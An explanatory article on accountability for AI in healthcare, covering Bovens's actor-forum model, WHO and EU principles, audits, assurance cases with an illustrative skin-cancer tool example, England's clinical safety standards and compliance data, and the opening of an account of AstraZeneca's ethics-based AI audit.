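# Accountability for AI in healthcare and how ethics principles are turned into auditable practice

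## What it means for an organisation to be accountable for medical AI

Accountability for AI in healthcare is the duty of organisations that build, sell or use medical AI to explain and justify their conduct to someone who can question it and act on the answer. Most of these organisations are hospitals, drug companies and software companies, and their AI ranges from programs that read X-rays to programs that predict which patients will get worse. Many have published ethical principles for it, which is fairly easy to do. An accountable organisation can also show an outsider that it follows its principles, and has someone inside it who answers for any failure to do so.

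When a medical AI tool makes an error, it may be unclear who has to show what, and to whom. For example, a hospital (the deployer) buys a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A software company (the developer) built the tool from the records of past patients at other hospitals. The software calculates a risk score from each inpatient's blood tests, pulse and temperature. If the score is high, the software alerts a nurse, and a doctor decides whether to start antibiotics. One patient who has sepsis gets a low score, and treatment starts several hours late. The doctor can explain the decision, but probably not the score. The hospital's managers can explain why they bought the tool, but they may never have seen the data behind it. The developer's engineers know the data but have never met the patient.

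The developer should show the hospital how well the tool performed, and on which patients. The hospital should show its board and its regulator that somebody checked the tool on local patients before relying on it. The doctor should be able to tell the patient what part the tool's score played. But it matters a great deal whether the hospital can demand the developer's test results or only request them, and common definitions of accountability disagree on this.

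### The industry's definition and the political scientists'

In the AI industry, accountability commonly means an organisation's ability to ensure quality, responsibility and protection over the data, algorithms and results of its AI. This wording comes from *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Delft University of Technology. The review drew it from *Operationalising AI ethics* (Camacho Ibáñez and Villas Olmeda, 2022), an interview study of how companies, chiefly Spanish ones, apply ethics guidelines. For the sepsis tool, it would roughly mean that the training records are accurate, the scores predict real cases, a named person looks after each part, and nobody can steal the records or tamper with the model.

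Scholars of government mean something else by the word. The Dutch professor of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being whatever person or body the actor answers to. He breaks the relationship into seven elements, all of which have to be present:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum.
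2. The actor has an obligation to come forward.
3. The actor must explain and justify, and not merely inform.
4. The subject of the explanation is the actor's own conduct.
5. The forum can pose questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about the last element. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from handing over information without commitment because a penalty is possible, even if no one ever imposes it. He deliberately uses the loose word "consequences" rather than "sanctions", so that bad publicity and a lost career count as well as fines and disciplinary measures. The forum need not impose these consequences itself. An ombudsman who can only expose mismanagement still qualifies as a forum if a parliament will then put pressure on the minister.

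Bovens also argues that transparency alone is not enough for accountability. A developer that posts its accuracy figures on a website is being transparent, and the figures may help a forum a great deal, but no particular body has to read them or can reject them as inadequate.

The industry definition lacks several of the seven elements. It includes an actor (the organisation) and a subject (data, algorithms, results), but no forum, and therefore no questions, judgement or consequences. It mentions "responsibility" without specifying whom the responsible person answers to. A developer could satisfy the definition with clean data, a named owner for every model and well-guarded servers, even if no hospital, patient or regulator had the standing to question the developer.

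The industry definition is still useful because it specifies what an AI company's account has to cover, which Bovens leaves open. He was writing about ministers and European agencies, and an account in his sense can concern money, procedure, legality or almost anything else. The two definitions fit together quite well. An organisation is accountable for its AI when it can ensure the quality and protection of the data, algorithms and results, when someone answers for each, and when a forum can test that claim and impose consequences for failure.

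Much technical work on "accountable AI" concerns the technology rather than who must answer for its use. Bagave and colleagues collected technologies whose proponents present them as contributions to accountability, including data provenance (records of where data came from and what happened to it), federated learning (training a model across several hospitals without moving the patients' records), blockchain storage, and methods for explaining a model's output. These can secure the data or make the model easier to inspect, but a hospital could install all of them without having to answer to anyone. Bagave and colleagues similarly regard explanation methods as one tool among several, not a solution on their own.

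### Accountability as a virtue

Accountability is also used more broadly to mean a quality of the actor. Roberts (2002), in *Keeping Public Officials Accountable through Dialogue*, starts from the idea that to be accountable is to have to answer for what one does or fails to do, and to be responsible for what follows. Bagave and colleagues read this as a virtue that an actor can have whether or not a forum is present. That reading goes a little further than Roberts, who also discusses courts, legislatures and professional codes as mechanisms of accountability. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, sets out the virtue view more fully, in which an accountable official or firm is willing to act in a transparent, fair and equitable way.

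People disagree about what accountability requires as a virtue. Bovens points out that the standards differ with the role, the institution and the period, and that no single scale can measure transparency, responsiveness and responsibility together. He also cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick, who found between 50 and 70 proposed bills with "accountability" in the title in each two-year term of the US Congress from 2001 to 2006, most of which hardly used the word again. Corporate statements about responsible AI invite the suspicion that they, too, use such words with little substance.

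There is still a case for treating accountability as a virtue. Roberts takes up a warning from Michael Harmon, a critic of attempts to control officials by rules, that people who only carry out the purposes of a higher authority stop seeing their actions as their own. A nurse who acts on every sepsis alert because hospital policy requires it, without thinking about the patient, might satisfy any number of forums, and no forum is on the ward overnight to watch. But Bovens's relationship is more useful to an outsider who wants to know whether a hospital or a vendor is accountable, because whether the relationship exists is a matter of fact. The outsider can check whether the regulator can demand the test results and what happens to the developer if it refuses.

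### Principal, agent and forum in a hospital

There is a third role when someone delegates power to the actor. Political scientists call the person who delegates the *principal* and the actor the *agent*. In the version that Bagave and colleagues take from Staffan Lindberg, citizens are the principal, the government is the agent, and the citizens themselves can punish the government. In medicine, patients delegate the care of their health to experts, but they cannot vote out a software vendor and may not know that the hospital uses the vendor's product.

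For AI, therefore, it helps to distinguish the principal from the forum. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) lists seven features of any accountability relationship, including the forum and the standards it applies. It also names three conditions that every such relationship requires: the agent recognises an authority, the authority can interrogate the agent, and the agent's power is limited. In Bagave and colleagues' framework, which builds on this work, the patient is the principal. The agent is the chain of people and organisations that collect and process the data, build the model and use it at the bedside. The forum is any institution that can demand justifications and pass judgement, from the hospital's management up to the state.

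The argument for treating the chain as one agent is that patients do not distinguish between its members and feel its effects as a single thing. This accurately describes the patient's position, but it is less helpful to a forum, which has to call a specific member of the chain to a hearing.

It is also unclear which forum would call the organisation to account. Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds, and a hospital with a sepsis tool could face them all: political (ministers and parliaments), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and inspectorates), professional (disciplinary tribunals of doctors) and social (patients' associations), though he doubts that social forums can usually judge and punish. Each applies its own criteria, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a data-protection authority may want the developer to hold as few patient records as possible,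 while an inspector of medical devices may want tests on many more patients. Bagave and colleagues add that in healthcare AI each organisation has its own overseers, no body oversees the whole chain, and information gets lost at the handovers between organisations.

The *problem of many hands* is the same difficulty from the forum's side. So many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider can hardly establish who did what. Bovens describes the conduct of large organisations as an interplay between "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and the sepsis tool could easily produce both. A committee chose the score at which alerts go out, two of its members have since left, the developer has updated the model, and the ward has got used to ignoring alerts during shift changes. The forum would struggle to establish which of these made the treatment late.

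Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can respond:

- It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, which spares it the search for individuals. A court that fines the hospital or the developer does this.
- It can start at the top and let the chief executive take the blame, leaving the executive to deal with subordinates.
- It can pick any member of the organisation and hold that person answerable for everything. Bovens finds this hard to square with ordinary moral intuitions, except in small bodies whose members decide together.
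- It can judge each individual by his or her actual contribution.

He considers judgement by individual contribution the fairest, and his example is the disciplinary tribunal that hears cases of medical error. In medical AI, though, this approach tends to single out the doctor, because data scientists have no real equivalent of a medical tribunal. Bagave and colleagues also observe that health professionals often bear the accountability for the final decision, even when several other parties shaped it. In Roberts's summary of Harmon, the worst version of this is called scapegoating, which means blaming one person to shield the institution. The summary also lists buck-passing, where people plead innocence because they lacked the authority or resources to do better. A vendor can make that plea if its contract describes the tool as mere "support" for the clinician. Bagave and colleagues want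 clinicians and developers to share accountability for decisions, partly to remove the incentive for scapegoating and buck-passing.

### Product, process and decision

Even when the forum and the actor are clear, the forum has to decide what the account is about. Bagave and colleagues sort the possible topics into three tiers.

At the product tier, an organisation is accountable for what it passes on to others. The framework lists three products in medical AI: the data, the model, and the clinician's treatment plan. Each has its own experts and its own rules, such as data-protection law for the data. For the sepsis tool, the developer would show that the training records were sound and that the model's scores predicted sepsis in patients outside the training data.

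At the process tier, where audits mainly belong, the organisation answers for how it made or introduced the product. The evidence consists of decision logs, operating procedures, earlier versions of the model and the trade-offs people considered. The hospital might have to show who set the alert threshold, what they knew about false alarms, and who trained the nurses.

Accountability at the decision tier concerns why a particular patient received a particular treatment. The clinician decides, but is influenced by a score and often cannot inspect how it was produced. Bagave and colleagues think that most current effort goes into the product and process tiers and that organisations neglect decisions. They see explanation methods as a way for developers and clinicians to inform each other at this tier.

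The scheme helps people notice gaps. A vendor may have excellent evidence about its model and none about how anyone at the hospital uses it. However, the tiers overlap. A model's performance can change after deployment because the patients, the data or medical practice have changed, which engineers call *drift*. Evidence about the product therefore goes out of date, and keeping it current is a matter of process. We also don't know how well the scheme works in practice. Bagave and colleagues derived it from existing literature and left empirical testing for later work. A fair test might involve having staff at a hospital and at its supplier sort their own checks into the tiers, then seeing whether they agree and whether they find anything missing.

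### What the WHO and the EU ask for

Much of what hospitals and companies have published draws on two sets of principles. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on AI for health in 2021 that contains six principles. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, republished it as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements that apply to AI in general but overlap heavily with the WHO's principles.

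| WHO principle | Nearest EU requirement |
|---|---|
| Protect human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Promote human well-being and safety and the public interest | Technical robustness and safety |
| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Transparency |
| Foster responsibility and accountability | Accountability |
| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
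| Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable | Societal and environmental well-being |
| (no separate principle) | Privacy and data governance |

The visible difference is privacy, but it is smaller than it looks because the WHO guidance discusses data protection and consent at length. The guidance also lists separate considerations for developers, for health ministries, and for hospitals and other providers. Those for providers begin with whether the AI technology is necessary and appropriate. A hospital that skipped this question when it bought its sepsis tool would struggle to justify the purchase later.

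On accountability the EU's expert group was fairly specific. As Bagave and colleagues summarise the requirement, it has four parts:

- *Auditability.* Internal or external auditors can assess the data, the algorithms and the design process. The sepsis tool's developer could not refuse every request by pleading trade secrets.
- *Minimising and reporting harm.* The organisation identifies, documents and reduces risks, and outsiders can report harmful effects. A nurse who notices that the tool misses elderly patients needs somewhere to send that observation.
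- *Trade-offs.* Where two requirements pull against each other, the organisation acknowledges the conflict and weighs it against ethical principles. A lower alert threshold catches more sepsis and also produces more false alarms, and someone should have written down why the hospital chose the threshold it did.
- *Redress.* People who suffer harm have a way to get it put right.

These four parts are much closer to Bovens's account than the industry definition is. Auditability gives an outsider something to question, and redress is a consequence. But the expert group did not supply a forum with power. Its guidelines were not binding, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describes the accompanying assessment list as addressed primarily to developers and deployers, who are the actors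 being held to account. The WHO guidance has the same limit, since the ITU labels its edition "informative" and free of mandatory provisions. An organisation can adopt either list and remain the only judge of whether it complies. The EU's later AI Act made several of the requirements legally binding for high-risk systems.

### Audits and records

A forum rarely has the time or staff to examine an AI system directly, so it depends on audits and on the actor's own records. Audits can be internal or external. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. They know where things are and can usually see everything, but they report to the managers whose work they are checking. External auditors are freer to criticise, but they need a contract or a law to give them access to the data and the model.

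Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit looks at the organisation's structures and processes: whether the hospital keeps a list of its AI tools, whether each tool has an owner, and whether anyone has the authority to switch one off. A technical audit tests the system itself, through its code or its outputs. For the sepsis tool, an auditor might run the model on last year's patients and compare the scores with their outcomes, separately for men and women and for different age groups. Neither audit can replace the other, because a hospital with exemplary committees can still use a bad model, and staff may fail to respond to a model that works well.

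Audits also differ in breadth. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks against a fixed list, such as a regulation or a company policy, so results can be compared across organisations. In an open-ended risk audit, the auditor starts by asking what could go wrong and for whom. This is slower and the results are harder to compare, but it can reveal a failure mode (a recurrent way a system goes wrong under particular conditions) that is not on any list. For instance, the sepsis tool might give low scores to patients whose medicines keep their temperature down. These distinctions can be combined in any way, so a hospital's own quality team can run a technical audit for compliance, and an outside firm can run an open-ended audit of governance.

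*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) defines an ethics-based audit as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles or norms. Mökander and Floridi observed one at the drug company AstraZeneca. Companies often undergo such audits by choice. These audits can still count as accountability, because Bovens allows the obligation to be self-imposed and gives voluntary audits as his example, but the rest of his elements must also be present. If the company picks the auditor, sets the scope and keeps the report to itself, it is hard to say which forum has judged it.

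Auditors in turn rely on documents. A *model card* is a short standard document in which the developer states what a model is for, how it was built and tested, and where it fails. The developer of the sepsis tool might use the card to restrict it to adults on general wards and warn that nobody has tested it on pregnant women. A *datasheet* is a similar document for a dataset, covering where the records came from, who collected them and with what permission, and which groups of patients have few records. Developers write both documents, usually before the sale, so the information depends on their candour and becomes outdated over time.

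The system generates an *event log* automatically while in use. The log records what data went in, which version of the model ran, what score came out and whether anyone opened the alert, along with the times. Bagave and colleagues mention a similar recorder in robotics, which its designers compare to an aircraft's flight recorder. They also cite Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, who want records to cover the whole life of a system so that outsiders can review people's choices as well as the software's behaviour. For the patient whose treatment came late, the log would show whether the score was low all night or rose at two o'clock and nobody looked. The hospital can find that out only if its contract with the developer gives it access to the log.

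## Turning published principles into claims that can be checked

An auditor needs a standard to judge a log or a model card against, and "ensure inclusiveness and equity", one of the WHO's six principles, is hard to use as a standard. Two auditors could agree on every figure for a sepsis tool and still disagree about whether the hospital had followed the principle. To make the principle checkable, the hospital has to derive narrower claims from it that could turn out to be false. Few organisations seem to have done this.

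### How far principles have reached practice

Camacho Ibáñez and Villas Olmeda studied companies through two focus groups and 22 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has set topics but can follow up on answers. They analysed the transcripts under four headings: ethics and principles in general, privacy, explainability, and fairness. The interviewees also brought up accountability and governance.

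The companies described many actual practices, but the study ends by recommending regulation for specific sectors, a data-driven culture, attention to an algorithm's whole life cycle, a dedicated code of ethics, and training in ethical issues. These are fairly basic, and presumably many of the companies lacked them. We can't infer from the study how common any practice is, because 22 interviews are too few and a company that agrees to discuss its ethics probably does more about ethics than most.

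More evidence exists for hospitals, though it concerns what researchers write. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 673 publications on hospital AI from before 2024 and recorded which of the WHO's principles each one discussed, separating in-depth discussion from brief mentions. For example, a paper counted as discussing equity in depth if it described how its developers had reduced bias, but not if it only called equity important.

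Equity was discussed in depth most often, in 49% of the publications, followed by transparency (45%) and autonomy (42%). Responsibility and accountability were discussed in depth in 29%, well-being and safety in 26%, and sustainability in only 6%. Only three of the 44 studies that developed a specific tool discussed accountability in depth. Ihaddouchen and colleagues concluded that these 44 studies acknowledged ethical principles but rarely put them into practice.

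The true figures for hospital AI research are probably lower, since the reviewers searched for papers that used words like "ethical" and left out any that didn't touch on the principles. On the other hand, the 44 tools were at an early stage and none was in routine use. A team testing a prototype on old records has less reason to decide who will be accountable for it on the ward. It is more discouraging that publications discussed an average of 2.0 principles in depth both before and after the WHO released its guidance in 2021.

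Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, describe ethical principles as the "what" and governance as the "how", meaning the roles, procedures and checks that put principles into practice. From more than 10,000 records, they found 19 governance frameworks for health systems and rated each from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less on implementability, which covers whether a framework deals with feasibility, likely barriers and the resources needed. The WHO's 2021 guidance scored 3, and a 2024 WHO document scored 2 despite having the highest overall rating. At least one framework, written for single organisations, scored 6, so a high score is possible. The ratings apply only to the documents, and a determined hospital might make good use of a vague one.

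Sabri and Alabdali (2026), in *From Algorithm to Policy*, analysed 3,780 articles and found that the number of papers on governance had grown by nearly 48% a year since 2016, faster than technical research on medical AI. But they also concluded that the main governance principles still lack validated measures, and that there is little evidence on how governance works in real clinics. By January 2025 only about 16 published studies had examined the effects of applying an ethics framework in healthcare, and five of those were preliminary trials of guidelines. So we don't really know whether patients are better off in hospitals that have adopted such frameworks.

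### Why the gap persists

Principles are hard to check partly because words like "explainable" and "fair" are vague. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* that whether a diagnostic tool is explainable depends partly on who uses it, since a trained professional and a member of the public need different explanations. A doctor may also have to explain how a tool was built, which an explanation of a single result will not cover. Even a clear statement such as "a 90% chance" can mislead, because it looks precise but may hide a wide range of uncertainty.

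Principles also conflict. To find out whether a tool works equally well for all ethnic groups, a hospital needs to record its patients' ethnicity and let someone analyse it, which reduces their privacy. Burr and colleagues mention the tension between safety and cost, since cost can decide a purchase even when a safer product exists. Lists of principles seldom include an order of priority, so the people doing the work decide case by case, often without writing anything down.

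A single principle, such as "ensure equity", can be measured in ways that conflict. Suppose a test catches 90% of cancers in each of two groups of patients and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy people in each, but 10% of the first group have cancer and only 2% of the second. Among 1,000 people in the first group, the test flags 90 with cancer and 180 without, so one in three flagged people has cancer. Among 1,000 in the second, it flags 18 with cancer and 196 without, so only about one in twelve does. People in the second group go through far more worry and far more biopsies for each cancer found. As long as the cancer rates differ, no tuning can equalize both the error rates and the chance that a flagged person has cancer, unless the test stops raising false alarms altogether. The principle doesn't settle which inequality matters more, so someone has to decide.

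Often no one is clearly responsible for putting a principle into practice. When data scientists at NHS England, the body that runs England's public health service, set out to define good practice for themselves, they noted that there were few practical examples to follow despite all the published guidance. They proposed focusing on being fair, transparent, value-adding and reliable, taking into account the roles of their cybersecurity, assurance and governance colleagues. This division of labour is sensible, but it works only if those colleagues know which principles they are responsible for.

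Wubineh, Deriba and Gemeda (2026) report in *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare* that checklists are the most common remedy, but they criticize the checklists for lacking technical activities that a developer could carry out. For example, a developer can tick "we have considered fairness" after a five-minute conversation.

### Are principles any use, then?

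Some critics think poor tools are only part of the problem. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, even though the usual lists resemble the principles of medical ethics, because AI development lacks things that medicine has. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient. Their profession has worked out over a long history what good conduct means, and it has tested methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors can also lose their licence. An AI developer may owe its first duty to shareholders and belong to no profession that could expel it. Two companies can therefore sign the same statement, behave quite differently, and both claim to follow it.

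The usual argument for published principles is that an ethics-based auditor would otherwise have nothing to compare a company's conduct with. AstraZeneca, for example, wrote a compliance document to turn its principles into requirements. A company that has publicly committed to fairness would also find it awkward to tell an auditor that fairness is not its concern.

The two positions are mostly compatible, because Mittelstadt's argument is about what principles can guarantee, and the reply claims only that they are a starting point. But the reply needs a qualification, since a principle alone gives an auditor something to examine but no threshold for passing. The principle is still useful after someone sets that threshold. If a hospital meets its own fairness target while an entire group of patients never gets access to the tool, critics can appeal to the principle to show that the target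 was badly chosen.

### Building an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a document that states a claim about a system and gives the argument and evidence for it. Engineers have long written them to show that dangerous systems are safe, first in the nuclear industry. Burr and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethical goals, including fairness and explainability. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have built a free online tool for writing these cases, the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform.

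In its basic form a case has three elements:

- a goal, such as "the AI system is explainable";
- several property claims, which together spell out what the goal means for this system;
- evidence for each property claim.

In a toy example from Burr and colleagues, one property claim is that trained professionals can explain how the system operates, supported by a survey of users. Another is that the model's features are meaningful to people in the field, supported by a description of those features. A reader who doubts that the system is explainable can check each claim against its evidence to find the weak one.

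In an invented example, a hospital group wants to show that a skin cancer tool is fair. A family doctor photographs a mole, and the software either flags it for an urgent hospital appointment or doesn't. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

The team starts by asking who might lose out. Skin tone is an obvious candidate, since a systematic review that Burr and colleagues cite found "massive under-representation" of darker skin in public datasets of skin images. The team might then write four property claims under the goal of fairness:

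1. The tool finds cancer reliably in darker skin as well as in lighter skin.
2. It doesn't achieve this by flagging nearly every mole on darker skin.
3. Patients with darker skin get photographed as readily as other patients with similar moles.
4. Hospital staff act on a flag equally fast for everyone.

The last two claims are about people, so no test of the software could establish them. Burr and colleagues stress that a team looking only at the model would miss unfairness that enters a tool from the society around it. For example, people who distrust clinics or can't easily reach them may leave few records for developers to learn from.

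The claim about finding cancer then needs a measure. Overall accuracy would be a poor one because it can hide a tool's failure for a particular group of patients. Burr and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who argues that a diagnostic tool is safe because it is right for 98 of 100 patients. But the two patients it gets wrong are the only two from a particular group.

A better measure here is sensitivity, the share of actual cancers that the tool flags, calculated separately for darker and lighter skin. The team also has to define an "actual cancer". If it counts only cancers that doctors found soon after the photograph, it will leave out many that the tool missed and nobody looked at again, making the tool seem better than it is. So the team counts any cancer that a biopsy confirms within 12 months.

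The team then decides that the tool must find at least 90% of cancers in each group. It should set this threshold before seeing any results, because a team that already knows the tool found 84% will be very tempted to call 84% acceptable. The number depends on clinical and ethical judgement about how many missed cancers doctors would tolerate and how well they do without the tool. The team should write down its reasons for choosing it.

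The hospitals then run the software on stored photographs from past patients whose outcomes they know. The photographs include 400 cancers in lighter skin, of which the tool flags 372 (93%), but only 40 in darker skin, of which it flags 36 (90%). Both groups meet the threshold, but that is not enough to end the check.

However, 40 cases are not many. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from 90% to 95% for lighter skin but from 77% to 96% for darker skin. The tool could be missing nearly a quarter of cancers in darker skin, and this test might well not have shown it. A careful team would have anticipated this and required, for example, that the whole interval stay above 80%. The tool fails that condition, so the team has to borrow photographs from other hospitals. If it gathers 100 cancers in darker skin and the tool again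 finds 90% of them, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%, and the tool passes. In the meantime, the hospitals can treat the claim as unproven and have a dermatologist look at every photograph of darker skin.

The claim also needs an owner and a review date. The owner should be a named person with the authority to suspend the tool, because a committee can't be reached at short notice and the developer has an interest in keeping the tool running. The review date is needed because the tool's input data can drift. If family doctors switch to a different camera, last year's test may be a poor guide to how the tool performs on this year's photographs.

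| Part | For the invented skin tool (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Principle | Ensure inclusiveness and equity |
| Claim | The tool finds cancer reliably in darker skin as well as in lighter skin |
| Measure | Share of cancers flagged in each group, counting those that a biopsy confirms within 12 months |
| Threshold | At least 90% in each group, with a 95% confidence interval that stays above 80% |
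| Evidence | Test of the current software version on stored photographs, including at least 100 cancers in darker skin |
| Owner | The lead dermatologist, who can suspend the tool |
| Review date | Six months after launch, then every year, and after any change of software or camera |

An outsider can now show that the hospital is wrong, which was impossible with the principle alone. But the table covers only one of the four property claims, for one tool and one way of dividing patients. A full case would need similar tables for false alarms, for access and for what staff do with a flag, and might have to consider age and sex too. A hospital with a hundred digital tools will have to choose where this much work is worthwhile.

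### England's clinical safety standards

England already has similar requirements, with safety as the goal. Two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, cover the clinical risks of health IT systems, including many that use AI. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks proportionately, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other organisations that deploy the systems.

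Both lead to a *clinical safety case*, an assurance case for the claim that a technology is acceptably safe. The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* says the argument in such a case is usually risk-based, so the writer has to show that people have understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. Under a compliance-based approach, the writer would only have to show that the maker had followed certain technical standards.

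The main working document is the hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the evidence that suppliers must provide, including a log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. For the skin tool, the developer might enter "fails to flag melanoma on dark skin", rate its likelihood and severity, and describe the remedy. The hospital would add hazards that the developer couldn't know about, such as a clinic with poor lighting or a weekend when nobody reads the flags. This is why both the developer and the hospital have a duty to assess safety. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, note that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every organisation that deploys the product has to make its own assessment.

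The standards also make someone responsible, which ethical principles often fail to do. Clinical safety officers are clinicians trained in digital safety, and somebody has to record the remaining risk that the organisation accepts on its patients' behalf. The standards cover fairness only partly. A tool that misses cancers in one group is a clinical hazard, but the hazard log may not include a group that is seldom offered the tool.

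Sources disagree about how binding the standards are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, a guide for developers, calls compliance "legally required", and Oskrochi and colleagues describe it the same way. But the supporting information for the national review states more specifically that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. A duty to comply came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has also allowed such a duty for IT suppliers. Future versions of the standards will probably use these powers, but the current versions date from 2018. NHS England's consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

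Compliance is poor. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking how many digital technologies they used and how many had safety case reports under each standard. The 178 that gave a total reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among deployments with assurance data, about 17% had both reports, 13% had one, and 70% had neither. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every technology they used, and 16 had both for none.

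These figures are for digital technology in general, and AI tools may do better or worse. The counts are also rough. Some hospital trusts reported three digital tools and one reported 1,115, which suggests that they didn't all count the same things. But 70% is too high to be explained by differences in counting alone. A missing report doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, but it does mean that the hospital can't show an outsider why it believes the tool is safe.

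The same researchers later looked into the causes. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports their findings that staff understood the standards poorly, governance was immature, the assurance processes didn't work well, and organisations treated the safety officer's job as an extra duty for someone with another job. The average hospital trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers and reported 107 deployments, or roughly 80 per full-time officer. Some organisations refused to answer the request on grounds of crime prevention, which the researchers took as a sign that those organisations had misunderstood what clinical safety means.

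No central body monitors compliance. In Bovens's terms, the standards give the hospital a duty to explain itself, but no forum regularly asks it to. In 2025, 11 focus groups told NHS England that they wanted better tracking and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. All 11 also said the standards lacked material on AI governance.

### When a tidy argument rests on poor evidence

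Oskrochi and colleagues counted safety case reports without judging their quality, so even the 17% may be too high. Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, thinks the standards are the right instrument but that people have reduced them to paperwork for getting through procurement. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026), he asks for safety officers to have more time, authority and protection. His view that the standards have become paperwork is one informed person's opinion, but it is what one would expect when a buyer checks that a document exists and few people read it.

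The structure of an assurance case offers little protection against this. The developer with the 98% accurate tool had a goal, a claim and a piece of evidence, so every box on a diagram would be full. The accuracy figure was correct, but it didn't support the claim.

The skin tool's case could fail in similar ways without anybody lying. The team could report 93% and 90% but leave out the confidence intervals. It could test the tool on photographs from the developer's archive, which may resemble the training data far more than the blurry pictures that family doctors take. It could test version 2 and deploy version 3. A board member with ten minutes to read the table would see no difference.

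There are some partial remedies. The table can require the sample size, data source and software version next to every result, so that gaps are at least visible. The team can state in advance what result would make it withdraw the tool. Most usefully, someone who had no part in writing the case can try to refute it by looking for patients on whom the tool fails. Those who wrote it have usually spent months on the project and want it to go ahead, so they tend to look for evidence that the tool works.

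But some organisations may not want a critical reader. Burr and colleagues cite an evaluation of healthcare safety cases by Liberati and colleagues. It found that the cases helped teams see risks across a whole system, but took a lot of time, varied in quality, and could turn up unwelcome information, especially where it might make senior leaders liable. A hospital that records a serious hazard and then does nothing has created evidence against itself. If no one outside the hospital reads the case, managers may be safer looking less hard for hazards. A regulator could change that by closely reading a sample of cases each year and treating a thin hazard log as a worse sign than a long one.

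## AstraZeneca's audit against its own ethics principles

In the last quarter of 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca voluntarily had an outside firm check whether its staff were following the ethical principles for AI it had published a year earlier. Two Oxford researchers, Mökander and Floridi, sat in on the meetings, and their account is one of the few detailed descriptions of an ethics-based audit from inside a company.

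AstraZeneca has its headquarters in Cambridge, England, and had over 76,000 employees at the time. It uses AI to search networks of biomedical facts for possible drugs, to analyse medical images, and to sort reports of side effects so that staff can deal with the serious ones quickly. A sorting error could delay a safety warning about a medicine.

### Five principles and four measures

AstraZeneca's board published its Principles for Ethical Data and AI in November 2020. Under them, the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and human-centric and socially beneficial. Drafting them took more than six months of workshops and consultations with employees, executives and outside experts.

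The company's business areas operate independently, so it let each of them build its own governance for AI as long as the result matched the principles. It supported them with four measures for the whole company:

- A *compliance document* broke each principle down into more concrete commitments.
- A *Responsible AI Playbook*, kept online and open to all staff, gave guidance on developing, testing and deploying AI and summarised which regulations apply to which uses.
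- A *resolution board* reviewed high-risk uses of AI, while an internal *consultancy service* advised project teams and monitored how they governed their projects.
- An outside firm carried out the *audit*.

About four full-time staff coordinated this work during 2020 and 2021. The consultancy service both advised projects and assessed them, which was slightly awkward because advisers have some stake in finding that the projects they advised went well.

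The compliance document matters most for the audit because it was supposed to give the auditors something more concrete to check than the word "fair". The table lists paraphrases of the commitments that Mökander and Floridi reproduce, with an assessment of how far an auditor could verify each.

| Principle | AstraZeneca's commitments | What an auditor could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Private and secure | Use data in ways compatible with their intended use; design systems to be secure | Quite a lot: the auditor can compare the permissions for a dataset with what the project did with it |
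| Explainable and transparent | Be open about the use, strengths and limits of systems; document algorithms "appropriately"; make decisions explainable | Whether documents exist, but not whether they are good enough, because that depends on an unspecified reader |
| Fair | "Endeavour" to use robust, inclusive datasets; treat people and communities equitably | Very little: a team that tried and failed to find inclusive data has kept its word |
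| Accountable | Match governance to a system's impact and risk; anticipate and reduce harm through testing and procedures | Whether riskier systems got more scrutiny, provided the auditor trusts the company's risk ratings |
| Human-centric and socially beneficial | Have humans oversee systems and answer for clear, expected benefits; respect dignity and autonomy | Whether a named person oversees the system and wrote down the expected benefit in advance; hardly anything about dignity |

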